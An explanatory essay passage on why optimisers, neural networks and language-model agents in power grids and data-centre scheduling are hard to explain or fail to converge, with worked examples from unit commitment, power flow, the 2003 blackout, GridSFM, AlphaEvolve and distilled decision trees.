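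Software can find a very good schedule without trying every one, but grid companies often have to stop it before it finds the best. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) studied how this affects the generators' owners. They used real offers from 276 generating units in New England and a simplified version of the scheduling problem. The cheapest schedule cost $8,074,003. They also tried an older method, which adjusts trial prices until the units' responses roughly meet demand and then corrects the remaining mismatch. It produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.53 and 1.82 percent more than the cheapest.

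For the grid as a whole, the eleven schedules were nearly as good as the cheapest one. For individual owners they could be very different. Between 109 and 141 of the 276 units earned a different surplus from the one they would have earned under the cheapest schedule. (A unit's surplus is its payment minus the costs stated in its offer.)

A newer method came much closer to the optimum but had similar problems when it stopped early. Its first schedule cost only $398, or about 0.005 percent, more than the cheapest one, yet it set the price in one hour at $114.95 per megawatt-hour instead of $59.72. Two units had submitted identical costs and operating limits. The cheapest schedule treated them identically, but every earlier schedule the software found treated them differently.

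Grid companies soften these effects with "make-whole" payments, which compensate a unit that would otherwise run at a loss. In the simplified problem, these payments almost eliminated the differences in surplus between the newer method's schedules, but they didn't in a fuller version of New England's problem. There, a schedule 1.2 percent from the optimum changed no unit's surplus by more than $3.07 per megawatt-hour, while another only 0.06 percent away changed one unit's surplus by $5.61. So a schedule closer to the best total isn't reliably closer to the best result for each owner. Sioshansi and colleagues said people could see the older method's prices as "black-box" pricing, since those prices often depended on the opaque repair step.

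The luck did not even out over the year that Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) simulated in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* They varied only how close to the optimum the software had to get before stopping. One generator's annual surplus differed by $6.6 million between the most and least favourable of four stopping rules, or 81 percent of what it would have earned under the optimal schedules. Another generator earned $234,000 less on one September day than it would have under the optimal schedule, while producing almost the same amount of energy. Most of the difference came from one hour in which the price was $60 instead of $502, because the software had chosen a different set of other generators to run.

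These are simulations with data from 2005, and the year-long study reused one day's offers throughout, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. But the simulations are enough to show that the grid had unexplained winners and losers before machine learning.

### Checking an answer without following the search

An owner who loses money this way can still learn a good deal about the decision. The scheduling software minimises a cost that engineers have written down. In the simplified version it is the sum, over every unit and hour, of:

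energy cost × output + no-load cost (if running) + start-up cost (if starting)

The rules are also explicit formulas. For example, supply must equal demand in each hour, each running unit must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and no unit may change its output too quickly. An engineer can check whether the finished schedule breaks any of them. The newer method also calculates a lower bound, a cost that no permitted schedule can go below. If a schedule costs $8.10 million and the bound is $8.05 million, no permitted schedule could have saved more than $50,000.

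The operator still can't give the owner of one of those two identical units a good reason why the other did better. But there may be no deeper reason, because swapping their schedules in the simplified model would normally leave the cost unchanged. Everyone can see that the choice is arbitrary. When a neural network rates two similar transformers differently, the cause may be a real difference between them that nobody can identify, or an accident of training. The utility would want to send a repair crew in the first case and ignore the rating in the second.

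A neural network also has a written objective, but it measures average error over past data, while an optimiser's objective applies to the particular schedule it has just produced. Staff can't tell from an average error of 6 percent whether tonight's forecast is sound, and they have no list of rules to check it against. They can compare it with other forecasts or wait until the evening to see whether it was right.

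Engineers can check an optimiser's schedule against its rules, but those rules describe a simplified grid, so a schedule that satisfies them could still overload a real line. Sioshansi and Tignor explain that grid companies therefore test the schedule in a more accurate model of power flows, tighten the limits if it fails, and solve the problem again. Engineers can check a schedule proposed by a neural network against the same rules. They have much less to check against when the network forecasts demand or chooses a control action whose value depends on what happens later.

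So AI opacity differs in kind from an optimiser's complexity mainly in tasks where nobody has written down the conditions a correct answer must satisfy. *Rational Opacity*, from the United Nations University, argues that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, and that this matters because people can question and appeal a flawed human judgement. The paper is about governance, but a similar point applies here. A generator's owner can challenge an optimiser's schedule by pointing to a broken rule or a cheaper alternative, but she has no comparable rule to point to if a neural network has rated her generator as unreliable.

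### What language-model agents add

The agents that review outages in California have a large neural network at their core, so their decisions are at least as hard to explain as the network's. Working in many steps makes them harder to explain. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent takes in information, works out what to do, acts, updates its memory and begins again. To act, the agent often makes a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a database or a grid simulator. A full explanation of the agent's decision then has to include what those programs returned.

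Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate over repeated steps. Suppose an agent reviews a request to take a power line out of service. It looks up similar requests, chooses which conditions to simulate, runs a power-flow study and recommends approval. If the most similar request dates from before a large factory opened nearby, the agent may simulate too little demand. Every later step could be reasonable, and an engineer who read only the final recommendation would see nothing wrong. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a minor error can spread.

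If the agent keeps notes from earlier work, it might also answer the same request differently on Monday and Friday because its notes have changed. To reconstruct Monday's decision, an engineer needs the notes as they stood on Monday. Al-Refai and colleagues propose that reviewers trace the agent's goals, intermediate states, tool calls, memory updates and assumptions. This is sensible but requires a lot of reading. If each review took 20 steps (an invented figure), reviewing 500 requests a night would take 10,000 steps.

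An agent may make different decisions on two runs, even with the same request and the same notes. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of approving a borderline request and a 10 percent chance of flagging it, two independent runs will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A careful explanation of one run could therefore mislead staff about what the agent would do on the next. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely word, which removes most of the variation, but tiny rounding differences can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely.

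Scheduling software that stops after a fixed time may also give different answers on a fast computer and a slow one. But engineers can compare the two schedules by cost and check both against the rules. They may have no similar way to compare two conflicting opinions about an outage request, in which case a person has to review the request.

An agent is in one respect easier to examine than a single network, because its tool calls can leave a record. An engineer can repeat the power-flow study and see whether she gets the same line loadings. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such testable evidence from a story that merely rationalises the outcome. An agent's written reasons for a decision may be only such a story, but if the study used too low a figure for demand, she could find that error in the saved copy.

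## Why AI-run systems sometimes fail to settle on an answer

Sometimes a system never settles on an answer. On a power grid, "it doesn't converge" can describe four problems. A solver may find no solution to its equations, training may never stabilise, a controller may push a voltage back and forth past its target, or several controllers that would each work well alone may keep disturbing one another. Only the training problem is specific to machine learning, and the other three can occur even when a system follows a rule that people can read.

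### Equations without a solution

Most power-flow programs use Newton's method to correct each guess at the voltages until the mismatch in the flows is small enough:

new guess = old guess − J⁻¹ × mismatch

J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes showing how much each mismatch changes when each voltage changes slightly. The program uses these slopes to calculate the correction that would remove the mismatch if they were constant. The slopes aren't actually constant, so the program has to repeat the calculation.

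The smallest useful example has one power source and one customer, with a line between them. Engineers scale the numbers so that a normal voltage is 1. Suppose the source is at voltage 1 and the line has a reactance (its opposition to alternating current) of 0.5. The customer needs a fixed amount of power for a purely resistive load, such as electric heaters. Van Cutsem (2019), in *Long-term voltage stability*, derives the most that the line can deliver to such a customer:

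maximum power = (source voltage)² / (2 × reactance) = 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1.0

So a load of 0.9 has a solution and a load of 1.1 has none. If *u* is the square of the customer's voltage, Van Cutsem's equations reduce to one:

u² − u + (0.5 × load)² = 0

Newton's update for this equation is:

new u = u − [u² − u + (0.5 × load)²] / (2u − 1)

Starting from a normal voltage of 1, the guesses for the customer's voltage are:

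| Correction | Load of 0.9 | Load of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.835 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 1.119 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.917 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.770 |
| 6 | 0.847 | 0.515 |

With a load of 0.9, the program finds the answer after three corrections. With a load of 1.1, it could keep correcting forever, because the left side of the equation never falls below 0.0525 and so can't reach zero. The guesses jump about because the slope, 2u − 1, is zero at a voltage of about 0.71. Near that voltage, the program divides by a number close to zero, which makes the correction very large. The line also delivers its maximum load at that voltage. Van Cutsem proves the same for the full equations, in which J has no inverse at the maximum load.

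In this example, the failure is a correct warning that the line can't supply the customer. On a real network, a failure is harder to interpret. *A Theory of Solvability for Lossless Power Flow Equations* (2017) gives three possible reasons for a solver to diverge: numerical instability, a bad starting guess, or the absence of any solution. *A Sufficient Condition for Power Flow Insolvability* (Molzahn, Lesieutre and DeMarco, 2012) explains that Newton's method is certain to work only if it starts close enough to a solution. An engineer whose program fails from one or several starting guesses still doesn't know whether the grid can supply its customers.

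*Power Flow as Intersection of Circles* (2018) gives an example of a false alarm, in which two methods failed to settle even though a solution existed. On a standard 14-point test network with 3.99 times its usual load, Newton's method diverged and a more cautious variant oscillated around the solution. A method that doesn't use the Jacobian found the solution.

A solver can also converge on the wrong answer. The load of 0.9 has a second solution, at a voltage of about 0.53, which would draw roughly 60 percent more current. Newton's method finds this one if it starts from 0.5. *Embedding AC Power Flow with Voltage Control in the Complex Plane* (2015) varies one power value between 1.0416 and 1.0424, all of which round to 1.042. Across that range, Newton's method gave five different solutions, and for some values it gave none.

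Molzahn and colleagues settle some of the doubtful cases by asking how far the operator would have to raise the controlled voltages before a solution could exist. In the small example, the source would need a voltage of at least √1.1, or about 1.049, to deliver 1.1. It has only 1, so the engineer can stop looking for a solution. On a large network, their calculation gives a lower bound on the necessary voltage. No solution exists if that bound is above the actual voltage, but otherwise the calculation doesn't settle the case.

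### A neural network always returns a number

A neural network trained to imitate the slow solver returns a voltage for a load of 0.9 and also for a load of 1.1. If it returns 0.70 for the load of 1.1, the answer looks plausible but is wrong, because at that voltage the line delivers only about 1.0 to a resistive load. The solver would have stopped without an answer and staff would have noticed, but the network's output gives them no sign that anything failed.

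Microsoft's *GridSFM* presents a neural network for a harder version of the problem, AC optimal power flow. The task is to find the cheapest combination of power station outputs that satisfies the power-flow equations and keeps voltages and lines within their limits. The neural network also gives a score for whether the case has a workable solution, which could in principle restore the missing warning.

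Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested the open version on two synthetic grids, one on the footprint of Texas and one on that of South Carolina, with 500 scenarios each. Two conventional solvers both failed on the same 2 Texas scenarios and the same 12 in South Carolina. The network answered all of them, and its score was little help at a cut-off of 0.5:

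- In Texas, no version of the network flagged any scenario.
- In South Carolina, the version that Microsoft released flagged all 500.
- After extra training on 10 South Carolina examples, the network flagged 10 of the 12 failures but also 311 of the 488 solvable scenarios.
- After extra training on 100 or 1,000 examples, it flagged none.

Solutions may have existed despite these failures. A third solver with looser tolerances reported success on at least six of the twelve South Carolina scenarios, although nearly all its answers on that grid overloaded lines. A different cut-off might work better, but two Texas failures are far too few to choose one.

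The network's answers to solvable scenarios also had problems that their costs didn't reveal. With extra training on 100 Texas examples, its costs were typically within 0.44 percent of the solver's. But in the median scenario, power in and power out differed by 89 megawatts at the worst point on the grid, while the two stricter solvers kept this mismatch below 0.001 megawatts. About a quarter of the Texas answers overloaded a line, as did every answer in South Carolina.

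Microsoft's *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026) reports that the network flagged an average of 94.3 percent of infeasible cases across 54 grids. Microsoft had trained it on other scenarios from the same grids, which may explain some of the difference. Kemabonta and colleagues couldn't determine whether their two grids were among the 54. Microsoft warns of "silently incorrect predictions" and says the network isn't meant for real-time operation.

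Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a coding agent that designs algorithms helped a trained neural network find feasible solutions to the same problem in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. A feasible solution satisfies the equations and limits, whether or not it is the cheapest. An operator that solved the problem every five minutes would get 288 answers a day, and at that success rate as many as 34 could be infeasible.

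In its announcement, Google doesn't say which grids it tested the network on or how large a violation can be before an answer no longer counts as feasible. Some of the remaining cases may have had no solution, which would make the network look better, or some of its answers may have been badly wrong. Google says the improvement significantly reduces the need for costly post-processing, so it apparently still expects some answers to need repair.

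An operator can quickly find bad answers by checking them against the power-flow equations, but repairing them takes longer. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs. A network that predicted voltages directly was at least 6,780 times as fast as the conventional solver but left small imbalances between supply and demand. A network that predicted the power stations' outputs and passed them to an ordinary power-flow program met all the load and was 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional solver. The second design gives up most of the speed, but staff can see when the power-flow program fails to converge.

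Kemabonta and colleagues also used the network's answers as starting guesses for a conventional solver. In South Carolina, guesses from a network with extra training on 1,000 examples made the solver 1.55 times as fast, while guesses from the network without that training made it almost four times slower. A bad guess slows the solver down, but the solver still has to satisfy the equations before anyone uses the result.

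### The failed calculation before the 2003 blackout

Control rooms dealt with failed calculations long before neural networks. A state estimator is a program that combines meter readings with a model of the network to estimate the voltages and flows everywhere. Staff use these estimates to simulate what would happen if another line or power station failed. On 14 August 2003, the day of the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, the estimator at MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, was of little use for most of the afternoon.

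The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that at about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution with too large a mismatch, because the model still showed an Indiana line in service after it had gone out. An analyst corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

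At 14:02 a line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. MISO's model did not receive that line's status automatically. At about 14:40, staff discovered that the estimator's trigger was off and switched it on again, but the estimator couldn't find a solution because the meters reflected a grid without the line and the model still included it. At 15:09 a MISO operator wrongly told the engineer that the line was in service. The engineer kept trying until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned the neighbouring grid company and learned that the line had tripped. The estimator then found a solution, and it was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the outages began to cascade.

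The Ohio line's outage had no significant electrical effect on the area where the trouble started. It mattered only because it kept the estimator from solving and left MISO without early warnings. The failure to converge was a correct sign that the model didn't match the grid, but it didn't show where, and staff needed almost 50 minutes to find out. A neural network in the estimator's place might well have produced plausible flows for a grid that still had the line, leaving staff with no sign of the mismatch.

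MISO's staff knew that they had a problem, but another failure that afternoon shows the danger of one that goes unnoticed. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and for over an hour nobody in its control room realised. Staff took the absence of alarms to mean that little had changed, and dismissed warnings from other people based on outdated information.

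Control-room software still fails fairly often. The reliability organisation NERC (2021) cites an analysis of 521 voluntarily reported events between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. The count includes every kind of lost function, so it doesn't measure how often an estimator fails to converge.

### Training that runs away

In reinforcement learning, a system often learns by estimating how much future reward it can expect from each situation. A grid has far too many situations to keep a separate estimate for each, so a neural network computes all the estimates from a shared set of weights. This method, called function approximation, lets the system handle situations it hasn't met, but correcting one estimate also shifts others.

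Suppose a controller for a battery has only one weight, *w*. It values a half-full battery at *w* and a full one at 2*w*. Prices are flat and there is no money to be made, so both values should be zero. The training procedure assumes that a situation is worth its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of whatever situation follows. The data contain only half-full batteries that charge until they are full and earn nothing on the way. The target for a half-full battery is therefore 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, then:

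new w = w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

Each update moves the estimate toward its target but moves the target away by a larger amount. After 100 updates, *w* is about 2,200 times its starting value, and the controller's estimate of the profit from charging a battery is far too high.

The value of *w* fails to settle because the records leave out full batteries, which earn nothing afterwards. If the records included them, each update on a full battery would multiply *w* by 0.6. Alternating these updates with the existing ones would shrink *w* by about a third each round, so it would soon approach the correct value of zero.

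Researchers call the combination behind this failure the "deadly triad": shared weights, estimates that learn from other estimates, and data from a different way of operating than the one the system is learning. Training with all three can diverge but often doesn't. Engineers reduce the danger by computing the targets from an older copy of the network that they update only occasionally. The danger is a particular concern for grid companies because they can't let an untrained controller experiment on live equipment. If they train it on old records instead, the records will contain few of the actions that the new controller would choose.

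Even when training settles, the result can depend on choices that look minor. Kemabonta and colleagues saw this when they gave Microsoft's network extra training for South Carolina. With 100 examples from a mix of scenarios, the typical error in cost was 8.56 percent, but with 100 examples that varied only the overall load, it was 2.19 percent. With 10 examples, the error was 4.51 or 10.45 percent, depending on which scenarios they used to choose the stage of training to keep. This was ordinary training on solved examples, which is usually steadier than reinforcement learning. They also changed the training setup between runs, so the numbers don't measure how much results vary by chance alone. Even so, a vendor who quotes only the best of several such results could make a network seem much more accurate than the next one the operator trains.

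Runaway training is relatively harmless before installation, because the estimates become absurd and nobody would install the result. It is much more dangerous in a controller that keeps learning while it runs equipment. An operator can avoid this danger by freezing the controller's weights and testing each new version before it goes into service, though the controller then adapts more slowly.

### A simple rule that overshoots

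A controller with frozen weights, or with no weights at all, can still fail to settle. Suppose a device holds a voltage near its target by absorbing reactive power when the voltage is high and supplying it when the voltage is low. (Reactive power flows back and forth without doing useful work, but it raises or lowers the voltage.) The rule is one line long: multiply the latest voltage error by a fixed number *k*, and respond with that much reactive power in the opposite direction. Each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by about *X*, the reactance of the line. If a brief disturbance pushes the voltage off target and has passed by the time the device responds, then:

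next error = −k × X × present error

If *X* is 0.5 and the first error is 0.04, a device with *k* = 1.5 absorbs 0.06 and pushes the voltage 0.03 below the target. It then supplies 0.045, which puts the voltage 0.0225 above. Each error is three-quarters as large as the last, so the voltage settles. With *k* = 2.5, the error goes from 0.04 to −0.05 to 0.0625 and keeps growing. It would reach 0.37 after ten steps, although protective equipment would probably disconnect something before then.

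Anyone can read this rule and predict exactly what the device will do for any voltage reading. But whether the voltage settles also depends on the line and on the delay before the response takes effect. If a storm knocks out a parallel line and *X* rises to 0.8, the device with *k* = 1.5 begins to multiply errors by −1.2 and becomes unstable, even though nobody has changed its settings.

Engineers have long known how to deal with this. One remedy is to have the device move only halfway from its present output to the one the rule calls for. With *k* = 2.5 and the original line, the errors are then 0.04, −0.025 and 0.003.

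A neural network makes the problem harder to spot, because it has no single *k*. It may respond gently to the small errors that make up most of its training data and far too strongly to large ones. Such a controller would pass a test on an ordinary day and start to oscillate after a serious fault. An engineer can measure how steeply its output changes at any given voltage, and for some neural controllers she can prove that the loop is stable over a whole range of voltages.

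Language-model agents also run in loops, and according to Al-Refai and colleagues, an agent's loop continues until it meets a stopping condition. If one agent drafts a plan for an outage and another reviews it, a revision that fixes one objection may bring back an earlier one, and the two could keep exchanging drafts indefinitely. A cap on the number of rounds would end the exchange and send the request to a person, but that person would get the hardest cases with the least time left to resolve them.

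### Controllers that unsettle one another

Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose a utility installs two of the devices with *k* = 1.5 at the same point on the original line. Each reads the same error of 0.04 and absorbs 0.06. Together they push the voltage down by 0.06 instead of 0.03, and on the next step they push it up to 0.09. A supplier who had tested only one device could still truthfully say that it settles.

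RAND, an American research organisation, has studied a version of this problem in which the controllers have their own interests. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an earlier simulation of an electricity system. Some players run power stations and want to keep their costs down. Others buy power for groups of customers and benefit from supplying more of it. Every player incurs a heavy penalty if total supply and total demand don't match.

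At each step, the program picks one player at random to reconsider how much power to produce or take. A communications failure may prevent that player from changing anything. Otherwise the player chooses an action at random, with better actions more likely:

probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

The player nearly always picks the best action when *T* is high and experiments more when *T* is low. Bad choices are therefore rare but possible.

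Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four AI advantages: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communications failures, or a higher *T*. They tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-enabled players on each side of the market, and about six on one side only. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

Only the wider choice of actions did harm. With one AI-enabled player on each side, the system improved slowly. With a few more, it improved faster and stayed fairly stable. With many, it improved fastest, but more and more runs then fell from the best overall score, which is close to zero, towards a poor but stable outcome. In the researchers' version of the original model, that outcome scored around −4.5 million, and no run that reached it recovered.

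Players without AI could choose only actions close to their current one, so a bad choice did little damage and the next player could make up for it. AI-enabled players could choose any action. When one of them made a large mistake, the next player often couldn't move far enough to correct it, or made another mistake.

This result is better treated as a hypothesis. It comes from a working paper without formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully replicate the model they started from. Their version had the poor stable outcome but also a much better, fragile one near zero that the original study didn't report. They suggest that different starting conditions or parameters may explain the discrepancy. The model also can't represent an overloaded line or a spreading blackout, so "instability" here means a fall in the players' combined score.

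The simulation's definition of AI matters even more. In the original model, every player could choose from all the available actions. Tapia and colleagues kept that ability for the AI-enabled players and removed it from the others, who represent people. Because the study varied one advantage at a time, the AI-enabled players considered more options but were no better at choosing among them. A real system with a wider choice would probably also make fewer large mistakes, but the simulation provides little evidence about whether that would be enough.

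In the working paper's model, players without AI can't move far enough to compensate for the moves of players with it. No player tries to interpret another's moves, so explanations of the AI's choices wouldn't have helped. RAND's summary for general readers goes further than the paper, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves.

Limiting how far any player could move in one turn did help. When the researchers also restricted the AI-enabled players to nearby actions, the runs settled at a score of about −970,000. That is far better than −4.5 million, but much worse than the roughly −15,000 the system averaged when only a few players could choose freely.

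## How much performance a readable model gives up

For many tasks, a model can be both readable and accurate, mainly because much of what limits accuracy is in the data and affects every model.

### Why a simple model can keep up

Some of tomorrow's demand for electricity depends on things that no forecaster knows today, such as whether a factory's furnace will break down. If this noise is unrelated to a model's own mistakes, the model's typical (root-mean-square) error follows from:

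total error² = noise² + model's own error²

Suppose the noise is 100 megawatts, a readable model's own error is 30 megawatts, and a neural network's is 10. The network's error on the predictable part is a third of the readable model's, but its total error is less than 4 percent lower, at 100.5 megawatts compared with 104.4. A few weeks of results might not show which model is more accurate.

Noise also lets many different models fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin argues that with so many models to choose from, at least one is probably readable. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and someone still has to find the readable one.

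The argument is weaker for raw images. A photograph of an insulator may have a million pixels, none of which means anything alone. If the camera moves slightly, a crack appears in different pixels, so a rule about particular pixels stops working. Long recordings of a line's current have a similar problem, because a fault can begin at any moment.

Readable models also do poorly when very many inputs interact. Suppose a grid's safety depended on exactly which of 20 lines were in service, with no simplifying pattern. A decision tree might then need a separate end point, or leaf, for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

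Engineers can sometimes avoid these difficulties by giving a readable model better inputs. They could replace the list of 20 lines with the calculated load on the busiest one. For the insulator, a neural network could measure the crack and a short rule could decide whether to send a crew. Staff still couldn't see how the network arrived at its measurement, but they could check it by looking at the photograph.

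### Google's scheduling formula

In Google's data centres, a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so a machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle. Google DeepMind describes this idle capacity as "stranded". Any cloud company can waste capacity this way, and *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) calls the waste fragmentation.

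Google looked for a better rule with AlphaEvolve, its coding agent. To use the agent, engineers supply an initial program and an automatic way of scoring any replacement. Language models propose changes to the code, and the agent stores the scored versions and uses good ones as material for further proposals. Here the initial program was the rule that Borg already used, and the scores came from a simulator that replayed past jobs and machine capacities from across Google's fleet. AlphaEvolve found this formula:

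score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

In the formula, *c* is the processor capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and *m* is the same fraction for memory. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, then picks the one with the highest score, though other objectives also affect the choice.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two machines have room for it:

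| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 16 cores, 10 GB |
| c | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| m | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| m/c + c/m | 2.00 | 6.56 |
| Score | −3.00 | −7.48 |
| Free after the job | 2 cores, 8 GB | 14 cores, 2 GB |

Machine A gets the job. On machine B, the job would have left 14 cores with only 2 GB of memory, so most of those cores would probably have stayed idle. The formula leads to this choice because the sum of its two ratios is smallest when the job takes equal fractions of both resources, and grows quickly as the fractions diverge.

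Google's engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, and they installed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the change matched the simulator's results, showing that the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would equal about 7,000 machines. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the formula had been in production for more than a year.

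Google DeepMind says it chose AlphaEvolve's code over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. But the company doesn't give the reinforcement learning results, so outsiders can't tell how much better the code performed or how hard anyone tried to improve the alternative. Google also had a commercial reason to present AlphaEvolve favourably.

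The 0.7 percent is Google's gain from replacing Borg's previous scheduling rule with the formula, so it doesn't show how much Google would have gained or lost by using a neural network.

### Reading a rule without knowing why it works

The formula's rankings are easy to calculate, but some are still surprising. Suppose one machine has exactly 2 cores and 8 GB free, so the job would fill it completely. Both fractions are 1 and the score is −4. Another machine has 40 cores and 160 GB free. Both fractions are 0.05 and the score is −2.1, so the formula ranks the much emptier machine higher.

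It isn't obvious why this should be a good idea. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* found some promise in the opposite approach, where the scheduler never starts a new machine if a job fits on one already in use. That study tried to minimize the time machines spend in use, which isn't quite Google's problem, so both approaches could be right. But an engineer can't tell from the formula whether its ranking suits Google's mix of jobs or is an accident that does little harm. The evidence that it works comes from the simulator and the measurements.

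Even the names in the code can mislead an engineer into reading part of the rule backwards. Google's published version calls the two fractions "residuals", which suggests what is left over, but they measure how much of the free capacity the job would take.

Engineers can read the formula to work out what it will do with a new kind of job, and they can change one term without retraining anything. But they would have to run the simulator again to find out whether the formula would still save capacity if customers started submitting jobs that need far more memory.

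This matters more as AI systems write more of the code. *X-evolve* (2025), which presents another system for evolving such rules, describes their logic as "easy to understand and debug". That seems fair for a one-line formula. But AlphaEvolve can evolve programs hundreds of lines long, and although an engineer could step through one, she might not be able to understand the whole program at once.

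### Copying a neural network into a tree

Before AI systems could write good rules, researchers tried to extract rules from neural networks. They ran a trained network in a simulator, recorded each situation and the network's decision, and fitted a decision tree to the records. The simplest version of this method often works badly. If the tree chooses slightly differently from the network, it can reach a situation that isn't in the records, where its next choice may be much worse.

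The usual remedy is to let the tree run, record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, add these records to the earlier ones, and fit a new tree to them all. Engineers repeat this several times. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) also gave extra weight to situations where a wrong choice would do more harm, and then pruned branches until people could follow the tree.

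They tried this on Pensieve, which chooses the picture quality of streaming video, and on AuTO, which schedules traffic in data centres. The trees lost less than 0.6 percent of Pensieve's performance and at most 2 percent of AuTO's. The neural networks had improved performance by 14 percent for Pensieve and by up to 48 percent for AuTO, so the trees kept nearly all of the gain. AuTO's tree was also about 27 times as fast as its network, which took 62 milliseconds per decision. Many short transfers finish before the network can decide, so the tree could manage a third more of them.

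*Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (Li, Lan and Papka, 2024) describes decision trees trained to imitate a neural network that decides which job a supercomputer should run next. With the larger trees, average waiting times were within 3 percent of the network's on one set of historical jobs and within 5 percent on another. Compared with running jobs in order of arrival, the trees cut the average wait by up to 70 percent on the first set and up to 36 percent on the second.

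But this network was small. It had three inputs (the job's size, its estimated length and how busy the computer was) and layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, for a total of 801 adjustable numbers. A tree with ten levels of questions can have up to 1,024 leaves, so the tree could be about as large as the network it replaced. So the result is weak evidence that a tree could copy a controller that reads hundreds of sensors.

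A tree can even appear to beat the network it copies. In *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a tree to copy Decima, a neural scheduler for large data-processing jobs. Jobs averaged about 191 seconds with the tree and 199 with Decima. Results varied by about 45 seconds either way, so the 8-second difference isn't very convincing. The researchers had also replaced Decima's method of dividing up computing workers with an equal split. When they restored Decima's method, the tree's times rose significantly, so the equal split probably explains the improvement.

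### What a copied tree reveals

A faithful copy also reproduces the network's faults. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, Pensieve should always have chosen video at 2,850. It did so only 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree that Meng and colleagues made from it switched in the same way.

They fixed the tree quite easily, though, by adding extra examples of the neglected picture qualities to its records. The new tree was about 1 percent better on average than the original network. To fix the network, they might have had to change its reward and retrain it for hours or days, without knowing whether it would learn to use those qualities.

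Li and colleagues used a tree to investigate a reward meant to reduce slowdown, which compares the total time a user waits for a job with the time the job takes to run. The main branches of the tree depended on how long each job had already waited, which showed that the network had learned something close to first come, first served, even though the reward penalised slowdown directly. A better reward cut average waiting times and slowdown by up to 66 percent.

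That is far more than the 3 to 5 percent lost in copying, so a readable model could be worth using if it helps engineers find even one such mistake. But the researchers had chosen the bad reward as a demonstration. Ordinary performance tests would also have shown that something was wrong, though the tree helped the researchers see what it was.

Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit on ten awkward cases. Decima did worse than a simple equal-sharing rule on all ten, and extra training barely helped. After the researchers tuned the tree on the equal-sharing rule's decisions, it roughly matched that rule, and a version with at most 50 leaves did almost as well as one with up to 1,000. For these cases, the operator could have used the equal-sharing rule instead of the network or the tree.

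### Leaving only part of the system opaque

Many schedulers rank machines by adding up several simple scores, such as how full a machine is and how long it would take to download the job's data. With eight of these, the total is:

total score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈ × score₈

In *Learning to Score*, Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to set the eight weights. An engineer could see from the weights and scores why one machine outranked another, but not why the neural network had produced those weights.

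In simulations, the learned weights improved a combined measure of speed and completed requests by 33 percent over fixed weights, the plainest readable rule. The improvement was 20 percent on clusters and workloads unlike those in training. This comparison somewhat favored the network, which could try several sets of weights in each experiment and keep the best, while the fixed rule had only one. When other search methods had as many tries, the network beat the best of them by 20 percent in familiar conditions and 6 percent in unfamiliar ones.

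An operator could choose the weights in a simulator and then freeze them. This would keep most of the benefit with little opacity at run time, because engineers could inspect the frozen rule and test it like any other.

### A readable rule that does badly on some days

In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a batch with limited room. Requests arrive one at a time, and the rule must accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The researchers compared the rules with first come, first served on real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

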